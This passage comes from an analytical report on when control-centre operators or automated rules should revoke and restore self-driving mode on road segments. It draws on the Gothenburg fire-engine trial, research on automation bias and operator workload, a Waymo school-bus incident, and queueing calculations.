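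Authorities have also been slow to prepare. Larsson (2021), in *Are we ready?*, interviewed staff at Trafikverket and the cities of Stockholm and Gothenburg about supplying data to automated vehicles. Larsson found that the organisations had fallen short of the official aim of leading the field, and attributed this to a lack of incentives, decisions and money. Two of the three had taken part in the 2017 project, so a successful demonstration was evidently not enough to make supplying such data part of their ordinary work.

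Kulmala and colleagues propose that a road operator and a developer make an agreement before the cars are deployed. The developer states which conditions limit its system, and the road operator states which of them it can report, where and from when. They then agree on the quality of the data for each condition. Such an agreement would show a control centre which warnings its operator can expect on each road, and where the absence of a warning does not mean that the road is clear.

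## Should a person decide, or should rules decide while a person watches?

In 2017, two people had to act before a segment in Gothenburg closed on central traffic control's advice. In 2018, software at both centres closed and reopened segments for fire engines without waiting for anyone. By 2019, the partners had adopted the principle that the central operator's screen should be only for monitoring. They showed that they could automate these decisions, but they never compared an operator's decisions with the software's on the same events, so their work does not show whether the automatic decisions were better.

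### The fire-engine trial

In 2017 the central operator could decide on each warning because few events reached the screen. This became impractical with fire engines, because the advice had to change as each engine moved. Drive Sweden concluded that sending advice as often as Volvo's cars needed it required a high degree of automation.

SOS Alarm, which answers Sweden's emergency number, added software to its dispatch system that passed on each engine's position and destination. It blurred the destination within a radius of 100 metres to protect the people who had called for help. The table shows how many messages central traffic control sent to Volvo at each grade of probability.

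| Grade | When central traffic control sent it | What Volvo's cloud did | Messages in the two-week log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of | The predicted path first included the segment | Left AD mode on | No figure published |
| Probable | The engine was 60 seconds away | Left AD mode on | 2,184, about 712 pairs of incident and segment |
| Certain | The engine was on the segment or very close | Revoked AD mode | 2,625, about 698 pairs |

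Volvo's cloud also restored approval automatically once the engine had left.

The partners demonstrated the system in public on 29 August 2018, with self-driving test cars and a fire engine. Evaluators from the research institute RISE saw the cars receive the order to leave automated driving mode before the fire engine reached them, and then give way. From 13 to 27 November, RISE collected the messages from 251 rescue missions by fire engines from selected stations, on calls with one of the two highest priorities.

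The log therefore comes from real emergencies, but it records only messages, not how drivers responded. SOS Alarm reported that the function had been "proved to save seconds, even minutes" for emergency crews. The evaluation does not support this claim, because RISE did not compare journey times with and without the system, and only test cars could have acted on a revocation.

### Fast messages about old positions

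A message took 253 milliseconds on average to travel from SOS Alarm to central traffic control. The round trip from there to Volvo's cloud took another 203 milliseconds. The partners called this second figure end-to-end latency, although it excludes the mobile connection to the car and everything the driver has to do.

The emergency services' radio network limited how often a fire engine could report its position, so a new position arrived only every 23 seconds on average. At 90 km/h, an engine covers about 580 metres in that time. It covers only six metres while a message travels to central traffic control, so a faster data connection would have made almost no difference. The partners wanted a position every one to five seconds, which would mean an engine at that speed travelled only 25 to 125 metres between reports. They also wanted to know whether the engine had its blue lights or siren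 on.

RISE excluded 17 of the 6,567 intervals from its average because each was longer than 200 seconds. That is reasonable for an average, and some of the gaps may have been pauses in a mission, but the long gaps matter most for a rule that closes and reopens roads. At 90 km/h, an engine travels five kilometres in 200 seconds, so it could cross a two-kilometre segment without sending a report. Software that treated the lack of reports as a sign that the engine had left could reopen the segment while the engine was still there.

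The message counts fit the slow position updates. An engine that is 60 seconds away will report two or three more times before it arrives, and central traffic control sent an average of 3.1 "probable" messages per pair. It also sent an average of 3.8 "certain" messages per pair, so if each position produced one message, the engine was on or near the segment for about 88 seconds. The 698 closures would then have lasted about 17 hours in total, or 0.3 per cent of the time on 17 segments over two weeks, so drivers would have lost very little use of AD mode.

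Other counts are harder to reconcile. RISE gives an average of 13 incidents per mission, or about 3,260 in total, far more than the 712 pairs that reached "probable". Many may have been early predictions that did not come true, or the software may have counted the same crossing again after recalculating the path. RISE also gives an average of 6.6 recalculations per mission, based on 241 missions, although the software was supposed to recalculate at every new position, about 26 times per mission. It is therefore impossible to tell how often a "risk of" message was wrong, which Volvo would need to know before closing segments earlier.

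The messages came in bursts of about 19 per mission. A mission with 26 positions at 23-second intervals lasts about ten minutes. An operator who had to approve every message would therefore have received one every half minute during the mission, then perhaps none for an hour.

### Four ways to divide the work

There are more options than leaving the decision to a person or to rules. Engineers have long used Thomas Sheridan's list of ten levels of automation, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything regardless of its supervisor. For live approval, four options cover the practical differences.

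| Option | Example | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The person initiates | The central operator in 2017, after a warning | The segment stays open |
| The person chooses among suggestions, or approves one | Volvo's operator in 2017, after receiving advice | The segment stays open |
| The system acts unless stopped | Software announces that it will close a segment in 20 seconds | The segment closes |
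| The system acts alone | Volvo's cloud in 2018, when a fire engine was "certain" | The segment closes |

The last column matters most for safety, because an operator may be busy, uncertain or out of the room. Under the first two options, cars keep driving themselves towards the hazard until someone responds.

Bin and colleagues use a simpler scheme with three levels. At the first level, software gathers and displays the data, and operators act on their own initiative. At the second, it suggests actions for the operator to choose from, and at the third, it handles tasks alone. They tried all three with simulated trucks in Carmenta's interface. The software notified the operator of incidents, suggested a lower speed for trucks on affected stretches of road, and automatically sent a control message when a truck crossed a virtual border, such as the edge of a zone for electric driving. The scheme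 has no level for a system that acts unless the operator stops it, although this may be the most useful option when there is a little time to spare.

Bin and colleagues expect all three rows to coexist in the same control tower. They propose that a tower has its own operational design domain, which determines what its software may handle and what it must leave to people. For the fire-engine rule, the domain might require that positions are recent and that there is no other reason to keep the segment closed. If either condition fails, the case goes to an operator.

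*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) allows a different level of automation for each stage of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In these terms, the 2017 prototype was already highly automated, because software collected the reports, matched them to segments and sent the new status to the cars. People's main task was choosing the action, and the 2018 project automated that choice for one kind of event.

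Such schemes are good for listing options but less reliable for predicting how well people will work under each. In a reply to another researcher's criticism of these models, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

### Consent and exception

When software acts only after a person approves its proposal, researchers call this management by consent. In management by exception, the system runs by itself and the person steps in when something goes wrong. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" make much the same distinction. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the first for a person who takes an active part in operating the system, and the second for a supervisor who intervenes only when necessary.

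An operator can approve a proposal without noticing what is wrong with it, as pilots often did in the experiments that Olson (1999) describes in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*. Requiring consent may therefore be less safe than it appears, even though nothing happens without a person. Consent also takes time. If a car is 90 seconds from an accident and the operator needs 30 seconds to read and approve a closure, approval uses a third of the warning time.

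Giving operators a short time to object avoids part of this delay, but it encourages them to let everything through. In its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control rejects a short time to veto because it would reinforce automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it.

The argument is weaker for closing a road, because an inattentive operator who fails to veto a closure usually just makes some drivers take over unnecessarily, whereas failing to veto an attack lets people die. But it applies almost fully to reopening a road, because the operator's silence would let cars drive themselves back into a hazard.

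Volvo could have let an operator veto closures under its fire-engine rule without delaying them. Its cloud took no action during the minute between "probable" and "certain", so it could have announced each closure at "probable" and given the operator that minute to cancel it. But with about 50 closures a day and hardly any reason to cancel one, operators would soon have stopped checking.

### Too early or too late

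Management by exception began in factories. In 1911 the engineer Frederick Taylor recommended that managers receive only summaries, in which an assistant had pointed out the unusually good and bad results. Air traffic planners later hoped to use the same principle to handle more aircraft. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft, and controllers would step in only when there was trouble.

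Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, asked four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to work through such a future using a drawn radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft had announced a climb, then immediately lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude reliably. Nobody knew how high it was or where it would land.

One controller wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft. Others objected that this would cause a scramble and might space the aircraft much further apart than necessary. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have flooded the controllers with messages. They considered controlling only the aircraft in front, but could not be sure what those behind would do. A general warning would have helped little because they could not say where the silent aircraft was going. They did not agree on a plan, and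 one finally suggested that the pilots could see the problem better on their own displays.

Dekker and Woods conclude that the supervisor faces a double bind. Acting early affects many aircraft and is hard to justify, while acting late leaves too little time to help. Their evidence is six people discussing a drawing with no time limit, so it cannot show how often this would happen, but the dilemma is easy to recognise on a road. If one caller reports an accident, the operator can close the segment immediately and perhaps make 15 drivers take over unnecessarily. If the operator waits for a second report and traffic is 200 cars an hour, another three cars drive towards the accident every minute.

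Segments make the operator's job easier than the controllers' in one respect, because closing a segment tells vehicles in general where not to go. In another exercise, controllers suggested that telling aircraft in general where not to go was simpler than directing each one, and would be enough.

A software threshold doesn't remove the dilemma, because somebody still has to decide beforehand when to act. Dekker and Woods warn that such thresholds usually trip too early or too late. They distinguish between an anomaly, when something unusual happens, and an exception, when those in charge are not coping with the situation. Software can often detect an anomaly, but recognising an exception takes judgement. For example, a lane closed with cones is an anomaly for every car, but an exception only for those that cannot merge safely.

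This explains why fire engines were a good place to start. No Volvo in AD mode could make way for a fire engine, so every fire engine on a segment was also an exception, and nobody had to judge whether a particular car would cope. Most accidents require someone to make that judgement, unless the manufacturer has worked out in advance which models can handle which situations.

Dekker and Woods would prefer software that continuously shows how close it is to its limits to software that raises an alarm when it can no longer handle the situation. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes what can happen without such a display. After an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 near San Francisco, the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, which the crew could not easily see. When they switched the autopilot off, the effort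 needed to control the plane surprised them, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

The three grades of advice in Gothenburg showed when a risk was growing. An operator could have checked the traffic at "risk of" and prepared for a closure at "probable". Volvo's rule responded only to the last grade, so the first two were useful only if somebody was watching.

Operators also need to know which events the rules cover. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors were unsure how their actions would interfere with the automatic corrections and often let faults grow worse. In a control centre, an operator might leave a segment open because they believe the software is about to close it, when no rule covers that kind of event.

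### How likely must a hazard be?

A simple rule can show when a closure is worthwhile. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *C* the cost of a needless revocation and *H* the harm that revocation avoids if the hazard is real. Revoking costs *C* in either case, because drivers have to take over whether or not there is anything ahead. Leaving AD mode on costs *p* × *H* on average. The operator, or the software, should therefore revoke when:

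*p* > *C* / *H*

If a needless revocation does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 50, revoking approval is justified once the probability of a real hazard exceeds 2 per cent. A hazard-light alert that is right half the time would easily justify closing the segment without waiting for a second car. If the ratio of the two harms were wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the threshold would lie between 0.4 and 10 per cent. A confirmed accident puts the probability well above that range, so the exact estimates matter mainly when the evidence is weak.

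The number of cars makes little difference to the threshold for closing. Doubling the traffic roughly doubles both the harm that closing causes and the harm it prevents, so their ratio stays about the same. But finding out quickly whether the hazard is real matters more in heavier traffic.

*H* is the harm that revocation avoids, which may be much less than the harm the hazard could cause. If a car would cope safely nine times out of ten without help, *H* falls from 50 to 5 and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. The same accident report can therefore justify revoking AD mode for an older model and leaving it on for a newer one. *H* also falls if the message arrives too late for drivers to take over properly, and *C* rises if a hurried takeover is dangerous.

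Volvo waited for "certain" before it closed a segment for a fire engine. If the log's 712 and 698 pairs describe the same events, waiting avoided 14 needless closures, but for each one avoided, Volvo lost up to a minute of warning about 50 times. Leaving aside the extra minute of closed road that acting earlier would have caused, waiting made sense only if one needless closure was worse than losing that warning 50 times. This seems unlikely, even if the main harm from losing the warning was a delay to the engine.

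The rule produces many false alarms at low probabilities. If the software closes segments when the probability is just above 2 per cent, about 49 of every 50 such closures will be needless. Drivers who keep taking over unnecessarily may respond more slowly or stop using AD mode. *C* then grows with each false alarm, and the threshold should rise with it. A manufacturer could send a warning or lower the car's speed when the evidence is weak, and revoke AD mode only when the evidence is stronger.

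### Should software close roads and people reopen them?

The same figures suggest that a control centre can wait for a person to decide before reopening a segment, but often not before closing one. Suppose an operator takes two minutes to decide, and about seven cars reach the segment in that time. If the segment has a real hazard and needs to be closed, the delay exposes seven cars to a harm of 50 each, or 350 in total. If the segment has become safe and can be reopened, the delay makes seven drivers take over unnecessarily, which counts as 7 on the same scale.

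Reopening also calls for stronger evidence. Drivers who know well in advance that a segment is closed can take over calmly. If a planned takeover is a quarter as bad as a sudden one, the segment should stay closed until the probability of a hazard falls below 0.5 per cent. Software may be able to detect a hazard from one report, but somebody may need to look at a camera or call the tow-truck driver to be that sure it has gone.

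The Gothenburg partners automated both the closing and the reopening of segments, which was right for fire engines. An engine spent perhaps 88 seconds at a segment, so a two-minute wait for an operator would have more than doubled the closure. The position data that caused the closure also showed when the engine had left. An accident report, however, can expire while the wreck is still on the road. Software can safely reopen a segment when it can detect that the cause of the closure has ended; otherwise a person should check. A person should therefore also check if an engine's position data stop arriving.

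If segments close automatically, one error can close them all at once. A faulty weather feed might report ice along the whole 34-kilometre route. With 2.5 cars in AD mode per kilometre, about 85 drivers would then have to take over at the same moment on a dry road. An operator who looked at the weather outside might prevent the closure.

The manufacturer could limit how much road the software may close without a person's approval, perhaps to the affected segment and the two before it. An accident happens suddenly but seldom requires a larger closure at first. A storm may require closing the whole route, but the operator usually has some time to decide. This limit would be too restrictive in a sudden, widespread emergency, so the operator needs a quick way to approve a larger closure.

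Another objection is that supervisors can't easily learn from intervening early because, as Dekker and Woods point out, doing so destroys the evidence of whether it was necessary. Supervisors may then become more relaxed until the next near miss, after which they intervene too early again. On a road, some of the evidence remains, because people still drive through the segment closed to AD and can confirm whether there was a hazard, though not whether a car in AD mode would have coped with it. To find out, the manufacturer could run the driving software in the background while the driver steers, and compare what it would have done with what the driver did.

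### What is left for the person who watches

The 2019 principle had a narrower purpose than removing people from live approval. That year's project passed hazard warnings between Volvo and CEVT vehicles and did not revoke AD mode. A driver can ignore a false warning, so the partners had little reason to make somebody check each one first. The principle also applied only to central traffic control, which gives advice. Even there, it was more an aim than a description of the platform, which the partners reported could send messages "automatically as well as interactively".

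Monitoring alone would not be enough for a manufacturer's centre. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight of automated decisions as actively monitoring the system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene if necessary. An operator who can see that a segment has closed but cannot reopen it meets only part of this definition. Olson describes a similar double bind in the cockpit, where pilots are responsible for the flight but may lack the authority to override the automation. Volvo's 2018 command centre largely avoided this problem because its staff could still manage segments and create advice themselves.

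The strongest objection to automatic closure is that a person who only watches gradually loses the ability to judge. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. According to Olson, people are poor at monitoring, and cockpit automation has tended to reduce workload when it was already low and increase it when it was high. A control centre could easily develop the same pattern, with long quiet nights followed by a storm in which several rules fail together.

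Having people decide when to reopen a road partly answers this objection. Operators would regularly have to work out what had happened and whether the road was safe again, and their decisions would have real consequences. But they would usually have time and several sources of information, so this work would not prepare them well to close a segment within 90 seconds based on one caller's report. The centre could train them for that with recorded events, asking for a decision before showing what the software did and what happened afterwards.

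If operators don't get such practice, the manufacturer should not rely on them to take over closures when the software fails. It would be safer for a second, simpler rule to close segments, such as those where cars depend most on outside warnings, and for the operator to decide which can reopen.

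## How well do people make these decisions?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which operators approve or revoke AD mode for a road segment or a route. The Gothenburg partners ran no controlled test of their operators, and in 2019 they listed operators' feedback as future work. The closest evidence comes from laboratory studies of people who watched or helped individual vehicles, and from an incident in Texas in which a remote assistant gave a robotaxi the wrong answer. This evidence is indirect because an operator who closes a segment is usually deciding about a place the cars have not reached yet.

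### Judging a road from a distance

People have situation awareness when they notice what matters around them, understand what it means and can predict what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley set out these three levels in the 1980s, and researchers still use them to study operators. An operator who sees an accident report on the map has reached the first level. At the second level, the operator works out that the wreck blocks the right-hand lane and that the company's older cars cannot merge there. At the third, the operator predicts when the first of those cars will arrive.

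A driver builds up this awareness continuously, partly from the sound and feel of the road. An operator in a control centre starts from a report or a camera picture, often when the event is already under way. The operator may know about an accident that the driver cannot see yet, but may find it harder to judge what is happening at the scene, such as whether a queue is moving or a person on the hard shoulder is about to step into the road.

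In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) review the research on remote operation and find the industry too optimistic. Companies often assume that a remote operator can simply replace the safety driver in the vehicle, but remote operators have poorer situation awareness, a heavier workload and less chance to intervene in time. Unreliable connections and delayed video make the job harder still. An operator closing a segment can tolerate a delay of a fraction of a second, but still needs to understand the scene well.

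### Stepping in when nothing is wrong

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to watch simulated vehicles driving around Coventry, England, and decide when one needed help. Each participant completed four 15-minute trials, with three, five, seven and nine vehicles, and saw a video from each vehicle on one large screen. The vehicles sometimes stopped, for about 20 seconds on average. Some stops were harmless, such as a wait at traffic lights. In others, the vehicle asked for help, failed to move after the light had turned green or stopped for no stated reason. Participants assigned any vehicle they thought needed help to another operator instead of helping it themselves, which makes the task a little closer to live approval.

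Besides the video, the screen showed a timer for each stop, a text message giving the reason and a coloured border. Green meant the vehicle was moving. Amber appeared after ten seconds and meant the vehicle had stopped, probably for a short time. Red meant the vehicle could not determine whether it would be able to continue. To test the amber alert, Bogg and Birrell withheld it during one vehicle's last stop in each trial.

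Participants stepped in less often with the alert, both when the vehicle needed help and when it didn't. The researchers had expected people to miss more stuck vehicles without the alert.

Research on detection treats a person's ability to tell real problems from harmless ones separately from their readiness to act when in doubt. An alert that reduces both justified and needless interventions may have changed only the readiness to act. That would be undesirable in live approval. If, as assumed earlier, a justified closure prevents 50 times the harm that a needless one causes, the operator should lean towards acting, and a display that reassures the operator discourages this.

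A simpler explanation may be that participants thought something had failed. They could reasonably have concluded this because, during the stops without an alert, the border presumably stayed green, the colour for a moving vehicle, while the video and the timer showed that the vehicle had stopped. Bogg and Birrell point instead to action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting, and to the tension people feel when a task is unfinished, but their experiment did not measure either. They recommend that a vehicle confirm when it is performing as expected and send nothing when it is unsure. That would be risky in a control centre because silence can also mean a broken connection.

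Participants were also more likely to intervene in longer stops, with a correlation of 0.83. Some of this is because longer stops gave them more time to intervene. A participant with a 1 per cent chance of stepping in during each second would do so in 11 per cent of 12-second stops and 36 per cent of 45-second stops, without becoming any more worried. But the interviews suggest that worry also played a part. Stops to pick up or drop off passengers lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54 per cent of needless interventions. Participants could not see what the passengers were doing, and one explained that the longer a stop went on without news, the more it seemed like a malfunction. An operator waiting for news of an accident is in the same position, so even an update that nothing has changed would help.

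### How many vehicles can one person watch?

Estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to 12, according to Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), which reports the main results of the same experiment. They attribute the range to studies that mixed watching vehicles with helping them, so their own participants only watched. Participants had the best situation awareness with five vehicles and monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and called for help that the vehicle did not need.

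The paper's abstract reports that people could cope with short surges to nine vehicles without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), reports that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. Both could be true if the drop was too uneven across the 24 people to be statistically significant. Nobody watched nine vehicles for more than 15 minutes, so the results cannot show how an operator would manage seven hours into a night shift.

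Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, according to the release. A car at 80 km/h covers about 290 metres in that time, a small part of the four kilometres it travels in three minutes. But the participants were already watching the vehicle. An operator who receives a new accident report also has to find the place, check the report and see which cars are approaching.

The operators' work in the simulation came from handling events, so the figure of five to seven vehicles doesn't limit how many cars an operator can have on a segment. Each simulated vehicle had a possible problem about once every ten minutes, so five vehicles produced about 30 events an hour and nine produced 54. If a real car needed help once in ten hours, it would take 300 cars to produce 30 events an hour. Nobody can watch 300 videos at once, so software would have to pick out the events, and the operator would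 depend on it to catch them all.

Some companies propose one operator for more than 30 vehicles, according to Bogg, Birrell and colleagues. This is plausible only if the vehicles rarely need help and reliably detect when they do. The first serious safety concern Koopman raises about remote assistance in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* is that a vehicle may not detect that it needs help. In one accident, a Cruise robotaxi with a pedestrian trapped underneath it sent a crash alert to the remote centre, but started to pull over without waiting for an answer and dragged the person along.

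### Choosing what the vehicle proposes

An operator advised to close a segment has to accept or reject a proposal, which should be easier than making a plan from scratch. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar difference with 23 people, aged 24 on average, who had never done the job. The participants guided simulated cars through motorway road works outside the cars' ODD. Each participant tried three methods, with one, two, three and four cars needing help at the same time, and had two minutes to deal with all of them.

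| Method | What the operator did | Workload, out of 20 | Usability, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | Chose one of the paths that the system offered | 6.1 | 82 |
| Waypoint guidance | Clicked a series of points for the car to follow | 8.0 | 65 |
| Trajectory guidance | Drew the path with the mouse | 9.7 | 58 |

Choosing a path also left cars waiting for the least time and kept them closest to the middle of their lanes. Drawing did worst, especially with four cars. The detailed results show that participants found choosing the most satisfying method. The paper's abstract reports lower satisfaction with it, but this seems to be a misreading of a scale on which lower scores are better.

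The test's design favoured choosing. At the standard zoom, an operator needed at least three inputs to bring a car through by choosing, seven with waypoints and ten by drawing. Nick, Lamesic and Deml found a much smaller difference in *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles*, where 35 people, most of them students, chose or drew a solution for cars stuck in real traffic scenes. Choosing took 16.9 seconds on average and drawing took 20.2, and the two methods did not differ significantly in workload or usability. A proposal probably helps more when the alternative takes more work.

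More requests made the job harder with every method. Average workload in the ROADS study rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four, and participants left more requests unresolved. Each car had only 200 metres of planned path left when it sent its request, or six seconds at the starting speed of about 120 km/h. When several cars sent requests at once, some were almost certain to stop and hold up their lane. An operator deciding about a segment should have minutes to do so, which is a good reason to expect better results, but nobody has tested this.

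*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, by Nick, Käppler and Deml, describes an experiment with 18 people. In the simplest task, participants only had to label an obstacle as a static object, a moving object or nothing in the way. This took 28 seconds on average, compared with 34 seconds to draw a path and 36 to set waypoints. The differences in time were not statistically significant, but participants rated labelling as the least demanding. They also became faster with practice.

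None of these three experiments measured how often participants approved a bad proposal or gave a wrong label. An operator who accepted every proposal without looking would have scored very well on time and workload. Nick, Lamesic and Deml list decision quality as a subject for future work.

### Accepting a wrong suggestion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias, which means trusting a computer's answer too readily. People overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they act on its advice when the advice is wrong. In a control centre, an operator might leave a segment open because no warning has appeared, even though a road camera shows a queue. An operator might also reopen a segment because the software has wrongly reported the road clear.

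The participants in Coventry nearly always did what the vehicle's message suggested. They stepped in 92 per cent of the time when it requested help and left it alone 94 per cent of the time when it did not. These figures alone don't show automation bias, because following a correct message is sensible. However, some stuck vehicles sent no request, so part of the 94 per cent may be people who failed to act because they saw no request. To measure the bias, researchers have to plant wrong suggestions and count how many people accept them.

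The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment from another field, in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort or when they thought well of AI. Rejecting advice on an operator's screen should therefore take no more clicks than accepting it. If operators have to type a reason for each refusal but not for an approval, the extra typing will lead them to accept some bad advice.

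Trained operators may do better than such experiments suggest. Of the studies covered in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. But experts can still miss errors, as the pilots did when they approved flawed proposals.

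The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure worsens automation bias, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the bias in pathology. The study also raises the possibility that a suggestion that is hard to verify encourages the bias even when a person has only one task. This is a concern for live approval, because checking an accident report may mean finding a camera or telephoning the road authority.

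In the driving experiments closest to this task, people in a simulated automated car accepted or refused its suggestions. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) reports that participants tended to blindly follow suggestions about overtaking or route choice. The researchers then tested an alarm that sounded only when people were likely to judge badly, including when they had 1.5 seconds or less to decide. A control centre could similarly ask operators to recheck only the kinds of advice they tend to accept too easily. However, the alarm test had only eight participants, too few to prove much.

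Whether an imperfect reviewer is worth having can depend on how often they refuse justified closures. Suppose software proposes 100 closures, 95 of them justified, and an operator catches half of the five needless ones. If a needless closure again does 1 unit of harm and a justified one prevents 50, the review saves 2.5 units. Wrongly refusing one justified closure causes a net loss of 49 units, about as much as the operator saves by reviewing almost 2,000 proposals.

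The balance reverses when the software proposes to reopen segments. If 95 of 100 proposals are right and the operator catches half of the five wrong ones, the review saves about 120 units, more than would be lost if the operator held up all 95 right ones. Even an operator who caught only one in 20 of the wrong proposals would do more good than harm if they held up fewer than about 12 of the right ones.

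### A wrong answer about a school bus

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading with its red lights flashing. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for such a bus coming the other way. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past without a crash while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board.

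The car had acted correctly by itself and a person's answer reversed that, so this was not a case of somebody trusting a machine too much. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause, and their preliminary report does not explain why the assistant gave that answer. Four other vehicles had already driven past the bus, which may have made it look as though nobody needed to stop. The wording may also have contributed, because it combined two questions, and a "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off.

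Even a very good assistant would sometimes cause this kind of error. Suppose that when a car stops and asks, the signals are active 90 per cent of the time, and that assistants answer correctly 98 per cent of the time. The chance that the signals are active despite a "No" is:

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16 per cent

A car that treats one "No" as final would therefore drive past active signals after about one in six such answers. If a second assistant had to agree, and their mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to 0.4 per cent. The real figure would be higher because both would probably be looking at the same picture. A short wait does little harm compared with passing a bus while children are crossing. The same applies to reopening a segment.

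The incident was one of many involving school buses. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes before Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

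Most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished updating its cars, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA's query is not a finding of fault. The incident counts describe what the cars did, so they do not show how often a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. Investigators would also need the number of questions that assistants answered correctly to calculate an error rate, and probably only Waymo has that number.

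### When warnings have to wait

An operator who always decides correctly can still decide too late if several warnings arrive close together. Suppose one operator takes a minute per warning on average and deals with warnings in the order they arrive. They arrive at random, and while some take a few seconds to handle, others take several minutes. Mathematicians call this an M/M/1 queue, in which the two Ms stand for random arrivals and random handling times and the 1 stands for a single operator. If λ warnings arrive per hour and the operator can handle μ per hour, the average wait before the operator starts on a warning is:

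*W* = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

Here μ is 60. With 20 warnings an hour, the wait is 20 / (60 × 40) of an hour, or 30 seconds. With 50, it is 50 / (60 × 10) of an hour, or five minutes. The last column of the table gives the share of warnings on which the operator has not decided after three minutes, which is how long the car in the motorway example has before it reaches the affected segment.

| Warnings per hour | Time the operator is busy | Average wait | Undecided after three minutes |
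|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 12 seconds | 8% |
| 20 | 33% | 30 seconds | 14% |
| 40 | 67% | 2 minutes | 37% |
| 50 | 83% | 5 minutes | 61% |
| 55 | 92% | 11 minutes | 78% |

With 20 warnings an hour, the operator is free two-thirds of the time, but one decision in seven comes too late for a car three minutes away. A manager who looks only at how busy the operator is might therefore think the centre has more staff than it needs.

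The average wait depends heavily on how long each warning takes to handle. Participants in the experiment by Nick, Käppler and Deml needed about half a minute per request. At that speed, if 50 warnings arrived an hour, each would wait only 21 seconds on average. But the participants dealt with one vehicle at a time and did not have to check anyone else's report. If a segment decision took 70 seconds instead of 60, the average wait at 50 warnings an hour would eventually rise from five minutes to about 41 minutes.

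A second operator sharing the same queue would cut the five-minute wait to about 13 seconds. Each would then be busy only 42 per cent of the time and might call for help too often, as the participants who had three vehicles to watch did. The centre needs this spare capacity, so it has to give operators other useful work. Checking whether closed segments are ready to reopen would suit them, since they can drop that work when a warning arrives.

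Waits in a storm would be longer than the table shows, because the formula assumes that warnings arrive independently. If bad weather triggers a warning for all 17 segments at once, the average wait is eight minutes and the wait for the last segment is 16. With 200 cars an hour in AD mode, about 53 would drive into that last segment before the operator looked at it. If the storm then produced 90 warnings an hour, the queue would grow by 30 every hour. Clearing a backlog of 30 afterwards would take 45 minutes, even if new warnings fell to 20 an hour.

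A single event can get many robotaxis into trouble at once. During a mass power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked streets and the company temporarily suspended its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A centre staffed for an average hour would have too few operators for such an event. If each warning takes one minute to handle, dealing with 17 within three minutes takes six operators, who would have little to do on most days.

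One operator could close the whole road faster if the system presented the storm as a single decision. If that decision took three minutes, every segment could close then, instead of the last one closing after 17 minutes.

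## What happens on the road when permission is revoked?

When an operator revokes AD mode, the cars must comply. A car with a driver on board prompts them to take over and makes a safe stop if they don't respond. A driverless car can only take another route, wait or stop.

### From the message to the driver

In a car like Volvo's, closing a segment ahead would start this sequence:

1. The manufacturer's cloud sends the segment's new status to the car.
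2. The car works out how far away the closed segment is and when the driver has to take over.
3. The car asks the driver to take over and gives the reason.
4. The driver looks up, works out what is happening and starts driving.
5. If the driver has not responded in time, the car makes a safe stop before it reaches the segment.

The car has to make its request early enough to leave room for the last step. If *v* is its speed, *T* the time it gives the driver and *a* how hard it brakes, the request must come at least this far before the closed segment:

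*d* = *v* × *T* + *v*² / (2*a*)

The table assumes a speed of 80 km/h and gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared. The last column shows how long a car four kilometres from the closed segment can keep driving itself before it has to issue a takeover request.

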